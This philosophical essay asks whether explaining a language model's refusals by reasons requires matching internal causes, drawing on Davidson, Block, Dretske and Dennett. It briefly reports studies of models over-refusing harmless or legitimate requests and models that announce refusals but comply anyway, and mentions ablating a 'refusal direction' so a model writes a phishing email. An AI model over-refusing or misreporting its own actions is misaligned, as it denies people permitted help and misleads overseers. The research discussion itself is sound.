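# Do psychological explanations of language model behaviour require matching causes inside the network?

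## What does it mean to say that a model acted for a reason?

A psychological explanation accounts for behaviour by citing a belief, an aim, a judgement, a concept or a reason, as in "she took the umbrella because she thought it would rain". People now explain the behaviour of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in the same way. They say that a model refused a request because it judged the request harmful, or that it has the concept of a lie. Hardly anyone checks what happened in a person's brain before explaining their behaviour this way. But researchers with access to a language model's network can read every number it computes, so they can ask what they would have to find among those numbers for the explanation to be true. They may not have to find anything in particular, or they may have to find a separate inner state for the judgement, at the right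 place in the chain of causes that led to the refusal. Philosophers of mind argued over the human version of this question for decades before language models existed.

Suppose that a user asks a chat model to write an email that will trick a company's staff out of their passwords. The model declines. It replies that it can't help with this, since the email could harm people, and it offers some advice on spotting such emails instead. Why did it decline? At least four answers come to mind:

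1. The request is harmful.
2. The model judged the request harmful.
3. Its developers trained it to decline requests of this kind.
4. Certain activations, numbers that the network computed while processing the request, produced the opening words of a refusal.

All four may be true together. The harmfulness of the request is a fact about the email and its likely victims, and it can only have affected the output through something in the model that registered it, or registered something that usually goes along with it. Training explains how the model came to be disposed to refuse, but leaves open whether it produced something that deserves to be called a judgement or only a sensitivity to the word "password".

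People sometimes cite a model's training to argue that it doesn't judge anything. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a similar mistake, which they call the redescription fallacy. The mistake is to reason that because developers train models to predict the next piece of text, models only predict text and therefore cannot reason. But a training objective does not fully describe what the trained system does. Activations underlie every output, so citing them neither supports nor undermines the claim that a model judges until someone says how activations and judgements must be related.

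### Reasons to refuse and reasons for refusing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason: normative reasons, which favour an action; motivating reasons, the considerations in light of which somebody acts; and explanatory reasons, which merely explain the action. In its example, Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. She has not, so nothing favours killing her. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, and the explanatory reason is the fact that he believes in it.

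In the password case, the fact that the email would help somebody rob people is a reason to refuse, whether or not anything in the model registers it. Whether the model *has* a reason depends instead on how the situation looks from its perspective. If the user is running an authorised security drill but forgot to mention it, there may no longer be a reason to refuse, even though the model still has one. Models can also refuse when there is little good reason to. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports that language models refuse to help users get around unjust or absurd rules.

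The reason for which the model refused may be only one of the reasons it had. For example, it might have both the harm to the staff and its provider's rules as reasons to refuse, but refuse only because of the rules. In 1963, the philosopher Donald Davidson used this difference between having a reason and acting on it to argue that reasons are causes.

Finally, a model may state a reason for what it did. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals by the justification in the text. A refusal could appeal to ethics, harm or the law, cite the provider's policy, claim a lack of ability, or give no reason. Most of the models gave ethical justifications. These statements are weak evidence of why a model refused, because developers in a sense supply them through training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides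 a training example of a refusal into a statement that declines and a rationale, and compares models trained on either component or on both. A model could learn to write "this could harm people" after "I can't help" even if harm played no part in producing the refusal. A model's words also do not always match its actions, since Li and colleagues found models that announced a refusal and then did what the user had asked.

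Most philosophers of action now hold that Othello's reason is *what* he believes, not his believing it. On this view, the model's reason for refusing would be the harm to the staff, which is not a pattern of activations. Inside the network, one could hope to find the state by which the model takes the request to be harmful, but not the reason itself.

On a stricter and influential view, an agent acts for a reason only if it sees something in favour of the act. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that it is unclear how the inner states of an opaque machine-learning model could ground such an attitude. He also argues that these models lack the recognisable concerns and beliefs an interpreter would need to show why a decision looked good from the model's own point of view. He is criticising software that explains a model's classifications, not explanations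 of the chat model's refusal in particular. If he is right on both points, "it judged the request harmful" might still be true in some thinner sense, as a claim about what the model detects and what effect the detection has.

### From a request to a refusal

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network first replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The initial list for "password" is the same whatever the surrounding sentence. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to a token's list, giving more weight to those that are more relevant in context. Millière and Buckner give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention adds information about the class to the list for "it". Each layer then does further arithmetic on the lists.

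The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. They change with the input, unlike the network's weights, which are set during training and stay the same from one request to the next. The network uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the procedure again, so a refusal comes out piece by piece, first "I", then "can't", then "help".

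Training has two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a corpus that often contains trillions of words. In post-training, developers adjust it using example conversations and people's rankings of its answers, to make it helpful and keep it from doing harm.

A list of 4,000 numbers, for example, is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a direction is a line in that space along which some feature of the input or output appears to vary. If **h** is the list of activations at some layer and **d** is a direction of length one, the dot product **h**·**d** measures how far along the line the point lies. It might be large for requests to build bombs and small for requests for soup recipes. Many researchers suspect that networks encode each feature across many units rather than giving each feature its own unit.

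To find such a direction, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, illustrate the method with truth. The probe receives the activations for many sentences, each with a label, but not the sentences themselves. For example, the activations for "China is bigger than the Vatican" are labelled "true", and those for "Russia is smaller than Hungary" are labelled "false". If the probe then labels new sentences correctly from their activations, the activations carry information that correlates with truth. Researchers could train a probe on harmful and harmless requests in the same way.

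This establishes only a correlation with truth. Friedman and Duede point out that "widely believed by experts" may fit the same labels nearly as well as "true". A harm probe might likewise be detecting a furtive tone instead of harm. Even if the activations carry information about harm, the rest of the network may not use it.

So researchers also change the activations and observe the effect on the output. They can remove the direction by replacing **h** with **h** − (**h**·**d**)**d**, add a multiple of **d**, or swap in activations from a different request. If the model writes the phishing email once the direction is removed, and otherwise behaves as before, that is some evidence that the refusal depended on that direction.

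As philosophers mostly use the word, a state *represents* harm only if it does more than correlate with harm. Millière and Buckner require that the state carry information about harm and that the system use that information. They add that a representation must be capable of being wrong. A smoke alarm set off by burnt toast is wrong only because it is supposed to detect fires. The usual proposal for networks is that training determines what a state is supposed to detect, by selecting the state for the function it performs.

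With a theory of this kind, we can learn from a model's errors. Suppose a model refuses a harmless request to write a password-reset email. If the internal state thought to represent harmfulness is set to "harmful", and changing it to "harmless" makes the model comply, then "the model misjudged the request" is a good description of the error. If the state was "harmless" all along, something else caused the refusal.

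*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) warns that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network (which philosophers call the vehicle) and for the condition in the world that it stands for (its content). "We found the harm feature" can mean that a direction exists in the network or that the direction stands for harm, and the second claim needs much more support.

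### Four demands on the explanation

Views differ on how much of this has to be in place before "it refused because it judged the request harmful" is true, ranging from nothing to a great deal. The four groups below are meant to make these views easier to compare. They are not an established classification, and many philosophers would fall between two of them.

On the **behaviour-only view**, a psychological explanation is true if it captures a robust pattern in what the model does and would do, however the network works inside. Suppose a model refuses to write a phishing email whether the request is in English or Portuguese, polite or rude, but will write a training slide on how to recognise one. On this view, that pattern is enough to make it true that the model refused because it judged the request harmful. The explanation is false if the pattern doesn't hold, for instance if the model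 writes the same email when the user asks for it in verse.

The **some-realiser demand**, which comes from the theory of program explanation in the philosophy of mind, adds a modest requirement about causes. The model's judging the request harmful must ensure, or at least make probable, that it has some internal property that produces the refusal. The property may be different for phishing and for explosives, and nobody needs to identify it in either case. Under this demand, the explanation can be false even when the behaviour fits it. For example, if a separate filter stops the phishing request before the model has processed it, no judgement by the model contributed to the outcome. In about 2% of the cases that Li and colleagues collected, an error message indicated that a safety filter had blocked the request.

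Many people who work with probes want more than that. They require the belief, concept or reason in the explanation to correspond to an identifiable internal state with the right causal role (the **distinct-state demand**). For example, harmful requests would activate the state, and the state would cause refusals. Goldstein and Levinstein take roughly this approach in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* when they ask whether models have both internal representations and dispositions to act.

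The explanation now fails if the state exists but removing it doesn't affect the refusal, or if there is no such state, only hundreds of unconnected triggers that together happen to cover most harmful requests. The second possibility is plausible. Millière and Buckner report that later research on a small model trained on board game moves found a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules, although earlier work had suggested a tidy internal map of the board.

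The **matching-structure demand** requires the network to have a state for each item in the explanation, and the causal relations among those states to mirror the relations among the items. For example, an explanation of the refusal might be that the model recognised that the email would deceive the staff, concluded from this that it would harm them, and declined because of the harm. Changing the deception state must then change the harm state, and the deception state must affect the refusal through the harm state. If instead the deception state triggers the refusal directly, while the harm state is active but has no effect on it, a probe would find both states, but "because of the harm" would still be false. Causal abstraction, a formal version of this kind of matching, compares interventions on a simple causal model with interventions on the network.

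### What makes it true, and what justifies saying it

All four demands concern what makes the explanation true, not what evidence justifies giving it. Someone who requires a distinct inner state may still infer that state from behaviour alone, as everyone does with other people. Even a person who thinks that judging consists entirely in behaviour may want to examine the network's activations, because they can help predict what the model would do in untested cases.

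Much of the recent argument is about how to find out whether a model has a belief, though it can sound like an argument about what makes it true that the model has one. Friedman and Duede hold that probes are too coarse to distinguish a belief from what philosophers call an acceptance, which is treating something as settled for the purpose of acting, perhaps only while the stakes are low. Distinguishing them requires varying the stakes and the evidence and watching what the model does. That is a good reason to study behaviour, but it doesn't follow that a belief is nothing more than behaviour, because the evidence for a state can differ from the state itself.

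Some philosophers hold that if beliefs and aims best explain a model's conduct, people are warranted in ascribing them without looking inside. Millière and Buckner describe this position, and Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a strong form of it. As stated, it is a claim about warrant, so a supporter of the distinct-state demand could accept it and add that the warrant lapses once someone looks inside and finds only triggers. Williams and colleagues think the contrast between behavioural and mechanistic methods is misleading, since odd failures in edge cases are often good clues to the mechanism.

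Explaining a model's behaviour by its reasons matters in practice mostly because the explanation shapes what people expect the model to do next. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) count an explanation of an AI system as successful if the system's further behaviour does not contradict the understanding it gives the listener. In their example, a self-driving car speeds because debris on the camera made it read a 20 km/h sign as 50. Someone who accepts this explanation will expect the car to stop speeding once the camera is clean. On their account, faithfulness to the system's inner workings helps but is not strictly necessary.

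Explaining a refusal by saying "It judged the request harmful" also creates expectations about the model's behaviour, and these can turn out to be wrong. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured false refusals, where a model declines a harmless task, under different wordings of the prompt. On a task about offensiveness, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time when the prompt did not force an answer, and across models refusals tended to fall as the prompts became stricter. The models are old now, but the stricter prompts changed the wording of the instruction and not the harmfulness of the task, so a judgement of harm cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps the models did judge the task harmful and the stricter wording overrode that judgement, as pressure might override a person's, but then the explanation has to include the effect of the wording too.

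*From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* argues that a person who bases a decision on an AI system's recommendation can often be properly responsible for that decision only if they have an explanation, and that an explanation that gives reasons is often the most suitable kind. Graff worries that talk of reasons will lead the same person to expect too much of the system and rely on it too heavily.

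Two models might refuse the same thousand phishing requests, one through a state that tracks harm and the other through a long list of triggers. If they respond differently to the next request, everyone can agree that the second model was not refusing because the requests were harmful, since even on the behaviour-only view its pattern of refusals was narrower than it looked. The case is harder if the list is so long that the two models would never respond differently.

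## Why might a reason have to be an inner cause?

Suppose two models would refuse exactly the same requests. Anyone who thinks only one of them judges the requests harmful must hold that a model's internal processes matter in themselves, not only as a way to predict its behaviour. One well-known argument for this view is about people, and it starts with the ordinary case of someone who has two reasons to do something but acts on only one of them.

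### Which reason was it?

In 1963 many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose" did not give a cause of the kneeling. Donald Davidson did the most to change their minds, with "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", published that year and now the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

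For Davidson, a reason consists of a "pro attitude", such as a desire, an urge or a sense of duty, and a belief that the action would satisfy it. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on.

Suppose you poison Charles, who is in pain. You want to spare him the pain, but you also want him out of the way. Davidson uses this case to show that people can be wrong about their own motives, but it also illustrates his argument that reasons are causes. Say you poisoned him only to get rid of him. You still wanted to spare him pain and believed the poison would do that, so this motive also made sense of the poisoning. A motive can therefore make sense of an action without being the reason for it. Something has to distinguish "you poisoned him and you wanted to spare him pain" from "you poisoned him *because* you wanted to spare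 him pain", and Davidson proposes that in the second case the reason caused the action.

Davidson's opponents, many of them influenced by Wittgenstein, thought that reasons explain an action by redescribing it. When we learn that a driver raised his arm to signal, we understand what he was doing. Davidson agrees that giving a reason redescribes the action, but he points out that we often redescribe an event by mentioning its cause, as when we call an injury a burn. The setting alone doesn't explain the action either. The driver may be approaching a turn and know that he ought to signal and how to do it, but raise his arm to wave to a friend.

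Some philosophers reply that an action's purpose cannot be reduced to what caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as holding that acting with an intention has a teleological (goal-directed) aspect that "causal guidance" by reasons leaves out. On this view, explaining why you poisoned Charles means saying what you were trying to achieve.

People can often tell, without looking inside your head, whether you poisoned a sick man to spare him pain or to be rid of him, because your purpose shows in what would have made you change course. If you had heard that his doctors had found a cure, you would have put the poison away if you wanted to spare him pain, but not if you wanted him gone.

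The case gets harder if either motive would have been enough by itself. You would have poisoned Charles to be rid of him even if he had been free of pain, and out of mercy even if you had liked having him around. It still seems possible that only one motive moved you that night. For a causalist, this means that only one motive set off the process that ended with poison in the cup. Someone who explains actions by purposes could look at finer details, such as whether you chose a painless poison. If those details also fit both motives, this person must either insist that only one was your purpose, which is the fact we wanted explained, or deny that there is any such fact. I don't think the denial is absurd, but it is a real drawback.

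Davidson's argument is therefore more a challenge than a proof. "Failing a satisfactory alternative", he recommends the causal account as the only one available that explains what "because" means when we say that someone acted because of a reason. A better theory of purpose could still meet that challenge.

He also doesn't claim that an action caused by a reason is always done for that reason. Suppose a guest wants to smash his host's vase, and the thought makes his hands shake so badly that he drops it. His desire caused the vase to break, but he didn't break it for that reason. Similarly, an inner state that tracks harm might disrupt a language model's later computation so much that the model falls back on a stock phrase, which happens to be "I can't help with that".

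Davidson requires surprisingly little of a cause. One critic, A. I. Melden, had demanded an event that occurs in all and only the cases where a man intentionally raises his arm. Davidson admits that there is no such event, but bridge collapses have no single common cause either. In the driver's case, it was enough that he noticed his turn coming up.

Davidson also thinks that a reason can cause an action without there being a law stated in terms of reasons and actions. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. There is no point in looking for a law that relates events reported on those pages, and looking for one that relates hurricanes to catastrophes is hardly more promising. The laws that apply to the case will use quite different concepts, and the laws behind human actions may likewise be neurological,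 chemical or physical.

A model might have two reasons to refuse to write a phishing email: the email would cause harm, and its provider's policy forbids it. If the model refuses because of the harm, then on Davidson's view its taking the email to be harmful must have caused the refusal. It doesn't follow that the same activations must also cause it to refuse to explain how to build a bomb.

### A machine with every conversation in storage

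Davidson assumes that the poisoner has beliefs and desires. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), asks whether behaviour could ever guarantee that something is thinking. He defends what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than others.

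The natural opponent of the view that a reason must be an inner cause is someone who believes in the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. But human judges are unreliable. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. If someone mentioned their father, it might reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

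Block therefore removes the judge and gives his opponent a better definition, on which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The usual objections to behaviourism don't apply to this definition. An actor can pretend to be in pain without being in pain, but it is hard to see how something without intelligence could pretend to be intelligent perfectly and without limit.

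Block's answer is an imagined machine that looks up everything it says, which Grzankowski (2024) describes in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*. Only finitely many sentences could sensibly open a conversation, each has finitely many sensible replies, and so on until the conversation ends. In Block's example, programmers have stored all of these conversations. When you type a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything said so far and prints the next line. It can chat about anything using only this lookup.

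Nobody could build Block's machine. If you could choose from 1,000 remarks at each turn, a table for twenty turns would have to cover 10⁶⁰ sequences of remarks, while the Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms. But Block is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, so he only needs the machine to be possible in principle.

Most people who hear the case feel that the machine doesn't think. If they are right, two systems could give the same replies to anything anyone might say to them, even though only one of them thinks. The machine would also refuse to write the phishing email and help with the training slide on how to spot one, in English or Portuguese, in prose or verse. Its pattern of refusals would have no gaps, but it seems wrong to say that it refused because it judged the request harmful, since only the programmers who filled in the table could have made that judgement.

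Block's machine would be bigger than the planet, so one could distrust our intuition about it. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts the intuition that the machine is unintelligent but disputes what Block concludes from it. He argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its inner processes. He compares it to a suitor who recites romantic lines that somebody else is whispering to him. I think this argument depends on what counts as "behaviour". The suitor could say the same words as a poet and differ only in where he got them. If behaviour includes the source of the words, then judging the machine by its behaviour already involves asking how it produced them.

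A system needs very little inside it to escape Block's objection, which rules out only one way of producing sensible replies. Block doesn't require the system to work as we do. In his example, we befriend Martians who talk and act just like us, and then their psychologists and ours discover that Martian minds work quite differently. Perhaps humans reason directly with English sentences, while Martians first translate them into a logical notation. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent.

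Even simple systems can escape the objection. A pocket calculator does, because it doesn't store the answer to every sum. Weizenbaum's program, which Block calls "totally without intelligence", isn't purely a table either. It builds some of its replies from the user's own words, turning "You don't agree with me" into a question about why the user thinks so.

### Are language models look-up tables?

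Some critics describe language models as nearly the same as Block's machine, as systems that memorise patterns in their training text and replay them with some randomness. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that this description is incomplete. A table only returns what was put into it, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't give the answer to 13 × 12. The way to test the description is therefore to give a model material that it can't have memorised.

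Yetman discusses an experiment of this kind by Patel and Pavlick. They showed a text-only model 60 examples that paired a colour's name with its RGB code, the three numbers that specify how much red, green and blue it contains. All the examples came from one part of the spectrum. Then they gave the model codes from a different part and asked for the names. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they had paired names and codes at random.

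The model might have memorised real colour codes from the web, though, so the researchers also rotated the whole colour space. Every colour now had the wrong code, but the distances and directions between colours stayed the same. Memorised codes would be no use, and the model scored 36%.

That score is far from mastery, although the scoring was harsh, since "wine" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "dark red". But a table of memorised pairs should have done about as badly on rotated codes as on random ones. Yetman takes the result to show that the model had learned something about how colours relate to one another, and makes a similar argument from Othello-GPT, a small model that made legal moves in Othello positions missing from its training data. The conclusion is only that models sometimes just retrieve what they have memorised, but not always, and that in the other cases they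 probably use representations.

What does "representation" mean here? Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient. An inner state *R* represents a feature *z* if:

1. *R* carries information about *z*.
2. The system can exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to *z*, which means behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
4. *R* plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

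The first condition has an exact form. The information that *R* carries about *z* is

I(*R*, *z*) = H(*z*) − H(*z* | *R*),

where H(*z*) measures how uncertain *z* is and H(*z* | *R*) measures how uncertain it remains for someone who knows *R*. If half of all requests are harmful, H(*z*) is one bit. A state that is always "on" for harmful requests and "off" for the rest leaves no uncertainty, so it carries one bit. A state that switches on and off at random carries none.

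Without the fourth condition, nearly everything would count as a representation of nearly everything else, because carrying information is so easy. For example, a street map of Toronto carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but the ink makes no difference to how people use the map to find the station.

A model might be a fuzzier kind of table that groups similar inputs together. It could translate the unfamiliar word "kitty" into French as *chaton* because "kitty" shares pairs of letters with "kitten". Yetman replies that sorting inputs by their shared features already involves representing those features. That seems fair, but this notion of representation is thin. A system that sorts words by pairs of letters represents their spelling and may represent nothing about cats. Showing that a model is more than a table therefore falls far short of showing that it judged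 a request harmful, and Yetman leaves open whether a model's representations ever amount to beliefs or concepts.

Yetman also thinks that no behaviour, however flexible, proves that a system has a representation. For example, Maha might be driving home from work when her partner asks her to fetch the children from school, a trip she has never made from where she is. If she comes home with the children, she may have used a map in her head, but she could also have tried every street in turn, or taken every right turn, which happens to lead to the school in her neighbourhood. Failing to fetch them wouldn't prove that she lacked a map either, since she might have had a perfect one and run into roadworks.

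This is a good reason to look inside, but only as a way of getting evidence. If Maha takes enough trips, including some in another city, the right-turn rule will fail, so we could also find out by watching her. Only a case like Block's, where no further test of behaviour would ever help, suggests that what is inside affects whether the explanation is true, as well as how we find out.

### Doing it because of what it means

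Grzankowski argues that whether a psychological explanation is true depends on the causes inside the system. He is responding to researchers at Microsoft who, in 2023, credited GPT-4 with "sparks" of general intelligence after giving it tasks inspired partly by psychological tests for people and animals. When a child passes such a test, he points out, we know that the child's brain works much as an adult's does. We know something similar about crows from evolutionary biology and studies of their brains. We don't have this background knowledge about a language model, which has also been trained on much of the internet.

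That too is a point about evidence, and by itself it doesn't rule out better behavioural tests. Clever Hans, the horse who tapped out the answers to sums, was reading cues from the people around him. Investigators found this out without looking inside the horse, by changing who asked the questions and whether that person knew the answer.

Grzankowski's main claim is that *how* a system does a task helps to determine whether it does it intelligently. Suppose a sentence says that John and Mary went to the shops, then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". A competent speaker would finish it with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences like this. It finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other. Grzankowski thinks that this is closer to counting repeats than to understanding what giving is, and I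 agree. However, a behavioural test could also detect a system that had only this rule, because it would complete "John and Mary were at home. John looked in the mirror and saw" with "Mary".

For Grzankowski, cognition requires a system to manipulate its symbols at least partly because of what they mean. It's hard to see how a system could do this. The philosopher Fred Dretske illustrated the difficulty with a soprano who sings a word that means "love" and shatters a glass with the note. The glass would still have broken if the same sound had meant something else, but not if she had sung about love at a lower pitch. The word doesn't break the glass because of its meaning. Similarly, a model's activations might mean "harmful" and cause a refusal, even though what they mean has nothing to do with the refusal.

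As Grzankowski presents it, Dretske solves the problem by asking how the state came to have its effects. For example, a creature might live among fruit trees.

1. Some state of its brain occurs reliably when ripe fruit is hanging overhead. The state *indicates* fruit, as smoke indicates fire. So far this may make no difference to anything the creature does.
2. Sometimes the state leads the creature to raise its arm. When there is fruit above, it gets a meal.
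3. Because of those rewards, learning strengthens the connection between the state and the movement. It does so because the state indicates fruit. If the state had gone along with wasps instead, learning would have broken the connection. In Dretske's terms, the creature has *recruited* the state as a switch for the movement.
4. The state now has a job, which is to indicate fruit, and so it *represents* fruit. What it represents also helps to explain why it causes the arm to rise.

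The last step depends on a distinction between two kinds of cause, which Dretske illustrates with a thermostat. When the room cools, a metal strip bends and closes a circuit, which turns on the boiler. The drop in temperature is the **triggering cause**, the event that starts the process. The **structuring cause** explains why the strip's bending turns on the boiler rather than, say, ringing a bell. In this case, an engineer wired the strip to the boiler because the strip's shape varies with the temperature. The strip's connection with temperature is therefore part of the structuring cause, whereas the meaning of the soprano's word played no part in making the glass liable to break at that pitch.

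A thermostat's states have meaning only because an engineer gave it to them, and Grzankowski thinks the same is true of conventional computer programs. The fruit-eater's state acquired its function through learning, without anyone assigning it. Training a neural network seems more like the fruit-eater's learning. Suppose that during training some pattern of activations tends to occur when a request is harmful, and that developers reward refusals of harmful requests. Training then strengthens the connection between that pattern and refusal because the pattern correlates with harm. On Dretske's account, the pattern now represents harm, and harm is part of the reason why the pattern leads to refusals.

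This gives "because it judged the request harmful" a stronger basis than a correlation. But suppose that a computer fault filled a blank network with exactly the weights of a trained one. The copy would refuse the same requests through the same activations, but nothing in it would represent harm, because nothing in it was ever recruited for anything. It is then unclear what the content adds to the explanation of today's refusal. In a footnote, Grzankowski suggests that structuring causes may differ less from ordinary ones than Dretske thought, because we can use both to work out what would have happened if things had been different. If the pattern hadn't gone with harm during training, the model wouldn't now refuse when the pattern occurs. That makes the content relevant to the refusal, even though the same weights would produce the same words whatever their history.

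It is also unclear what training recruits a state to indicate. Developers reward the refusals they approve of, so a state that tracks requests the developers would want the model to refuse would do just as well in training as one that tracks harm. Biologists and philosophers have the same trouble with toads, whose brains might represent flies, small moving shadows or food. Grzankowski is encouraged that careful experiments have narrowed the options in that case.

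He also gives an example in which the content of an inner state seems to matter a great deal. Two models that assess mortgage applications both reject every Hispanic applicant. One responds to a bizarre, financially irrelevant property that coincides with being Hispanic purely by chance. The other represents the applicants' ethnicity and uses it. A bank should stop using both models, but only the second rejects people because they are Hispanic.

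Goldstein and Levinstein also require inner states to help cause behaviour, but this is only one of five conditions they collect from different theories of representation. The states must also carry information about the world, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and have come about through selection, much as in Dretske's account. They argue that language models meet all five conditions.

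The second item on the list is causal effectiveness, which is traced to Jerry Fodor. Researchers can test for it by changing the model's activations. After "I ate these", a model should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple". If researchers edit its representation of "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely than "apples", the model was using that representation to predict the next word.

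A model that met all five conditions might still lack beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein think these also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that models have such dispositions inconclusive.

Of the four demands on psychological explanations, Davidson's argument supports the some-realiser demand. There has to be a cause, but it can differ between occasions, and nobody has to find it. His argument comes closer to supporting the distinct-state demand when an agent has two reasons at once, because something must then make it true that the model acted because of the harm and not because of the policy. Block's machine is a problem for the behaviour-only view, but it supports at most the some-realiser demand with look-up tables excluded. Grzankowski's use of Dretske supports the distinct-state demand, since a particular state has to carry the information and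 be recruited for carrying it. Goldstein and Levinstein's second condition also supports that demand. Their condition about reasoning gives some support to the matching-structure demand, and the other arguments give it none.

None of this shows that every ordinary psychological word needs an inner state of its own. According to Davidson, when we learn that a man boasted from vanity, we learn that he wanted other people's admiration and thought boasting would win it. There doesn't have to be a further state of vanity behind the boast. "The model refused because it's cautious" could be true in the same way, even if nothing inside the network corresponds to caution.

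## Can a pattern in behaviour be enough?

Davidson thought that reasons are causes, but he also held that a fully informed interpreter of someone's speech and conduct could learn everything there is to learn about their beliefs without looking inside their head. On this view, which philosophers call interpretationism, a system has a belief if its behaviour makes good sense on the assumption that it is rational and has that belief, along with suitable aims. On a closely related view, dispositionalism, to have a belief is to be disposed to act in certain ways across many actual and possible situations. Both are versions of the behaviour-only view.

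Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote a dispositionalist definition of desire and belief from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. On this definition, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true.

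Beliefs and aims are defined partly in terms of each other, so a single action never settles what somebody believes. A man who carries an umbrella on a grey morning may expect rain and want to stay dry, or he may expect sunshine and want to look smart. An interpreter has to watch him on other mornings and find the set of beliefs and aims that best fits his behaviour. The interpreter also has to assume that he is roughly rational. If he might expect rain, want to stay dry and still leave the umbrella at home for no reason, his behaviour would fit any belief.

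Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain why an interpretationist can deny that a falling apple wants to reach the ground. Behaviour is "well explained" by beliefs and desires, roughly, if they give a much simpler explanation than the alternatives and predict accurately across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. Gravity is at least as simple an explanation as the apple's desire and predicts better. But if a woman buys a cup of coffee, an explanation in terms of her cells would be enormously complicated and would predict little that "she wanted coffee" doesn't.

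Neither view requires any particular internal structure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a simulated town whose characters run on a language model. One character had the goal of throwing a Valentine's Day party, and it invited the other residents and asked them what they would like to do there. Without that goal, little connects these conversations. The program also stored the goal as an English sentence and fed it to the language model, so in this case an inner state does match the explanation. But an interpretationist would say that a character that planned the same party without such a sentence wanted the party just as much.

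### When is a pattern real?

People see faces in clouds, so one might worry that beliefs are patterns of this sort, which exist only for the person looking. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answers with a test from information theory. Imagine a picture made of 900 dots that form black and white bars, except that a printer has flipped some of the dots at random. You could send the picture to a friend by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. Or you could send "bars, except for the following dots" and list the exceptions. If a fraction *p* of the dots are wrong, the list of exceptions takes on average about

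H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits per dot. With 1% of the dots flipped, that comes to about 73 bits for the whole picture. With 10% flipped it is 422, and with 25% it is 730. At 50% you are back to 900 and the bars have gone. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody has thought of it. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, sums this up by saying that being a pattern rests on data compressibility.

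"It refuses harmful requests" is a short description of a great deal of text. A complete record of the network's arithmetic would predict the same text without errors, but it would be far longer. The short description can still hold despite some exceptions, just as the bars are still a pattern when some dots are wrong. A model that occasionally helps with a phishing email may still have a real tendency to refuse harmful requests.

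Two interpreters might also find different patterns in the same person's behaviour, each treating as noise some of what the other explains. Dennett accepts that they could attribute different beliefs to the person, and even make different predictions, without any deeper fact that makes one of them right.

His test applies to the behaviour, not to what produces it. The replies of Block's look-up machine would compress as well as a thinking person's, so an interpretationist who wants to deny that the machine thinks needs an extra condition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a "supplemented" interpretationism, on which the right behaviour is enough for belief only if certain background conditions also hold. A ban on look-up tables could be one of these conditions, but then behaviour alone would not be quite enough for belief.

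### The queen that comes out early

In a 1970s review of a book by Jerry Fodor, Dennett repeated a complaint he had heard from the designer of a chess program, that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet no line of the program contained anything like "get the queen out early". The program might, for example, score positions by how many squares its pieces attack. The queen attacks the most, so moves that bring it out would tend to score well.

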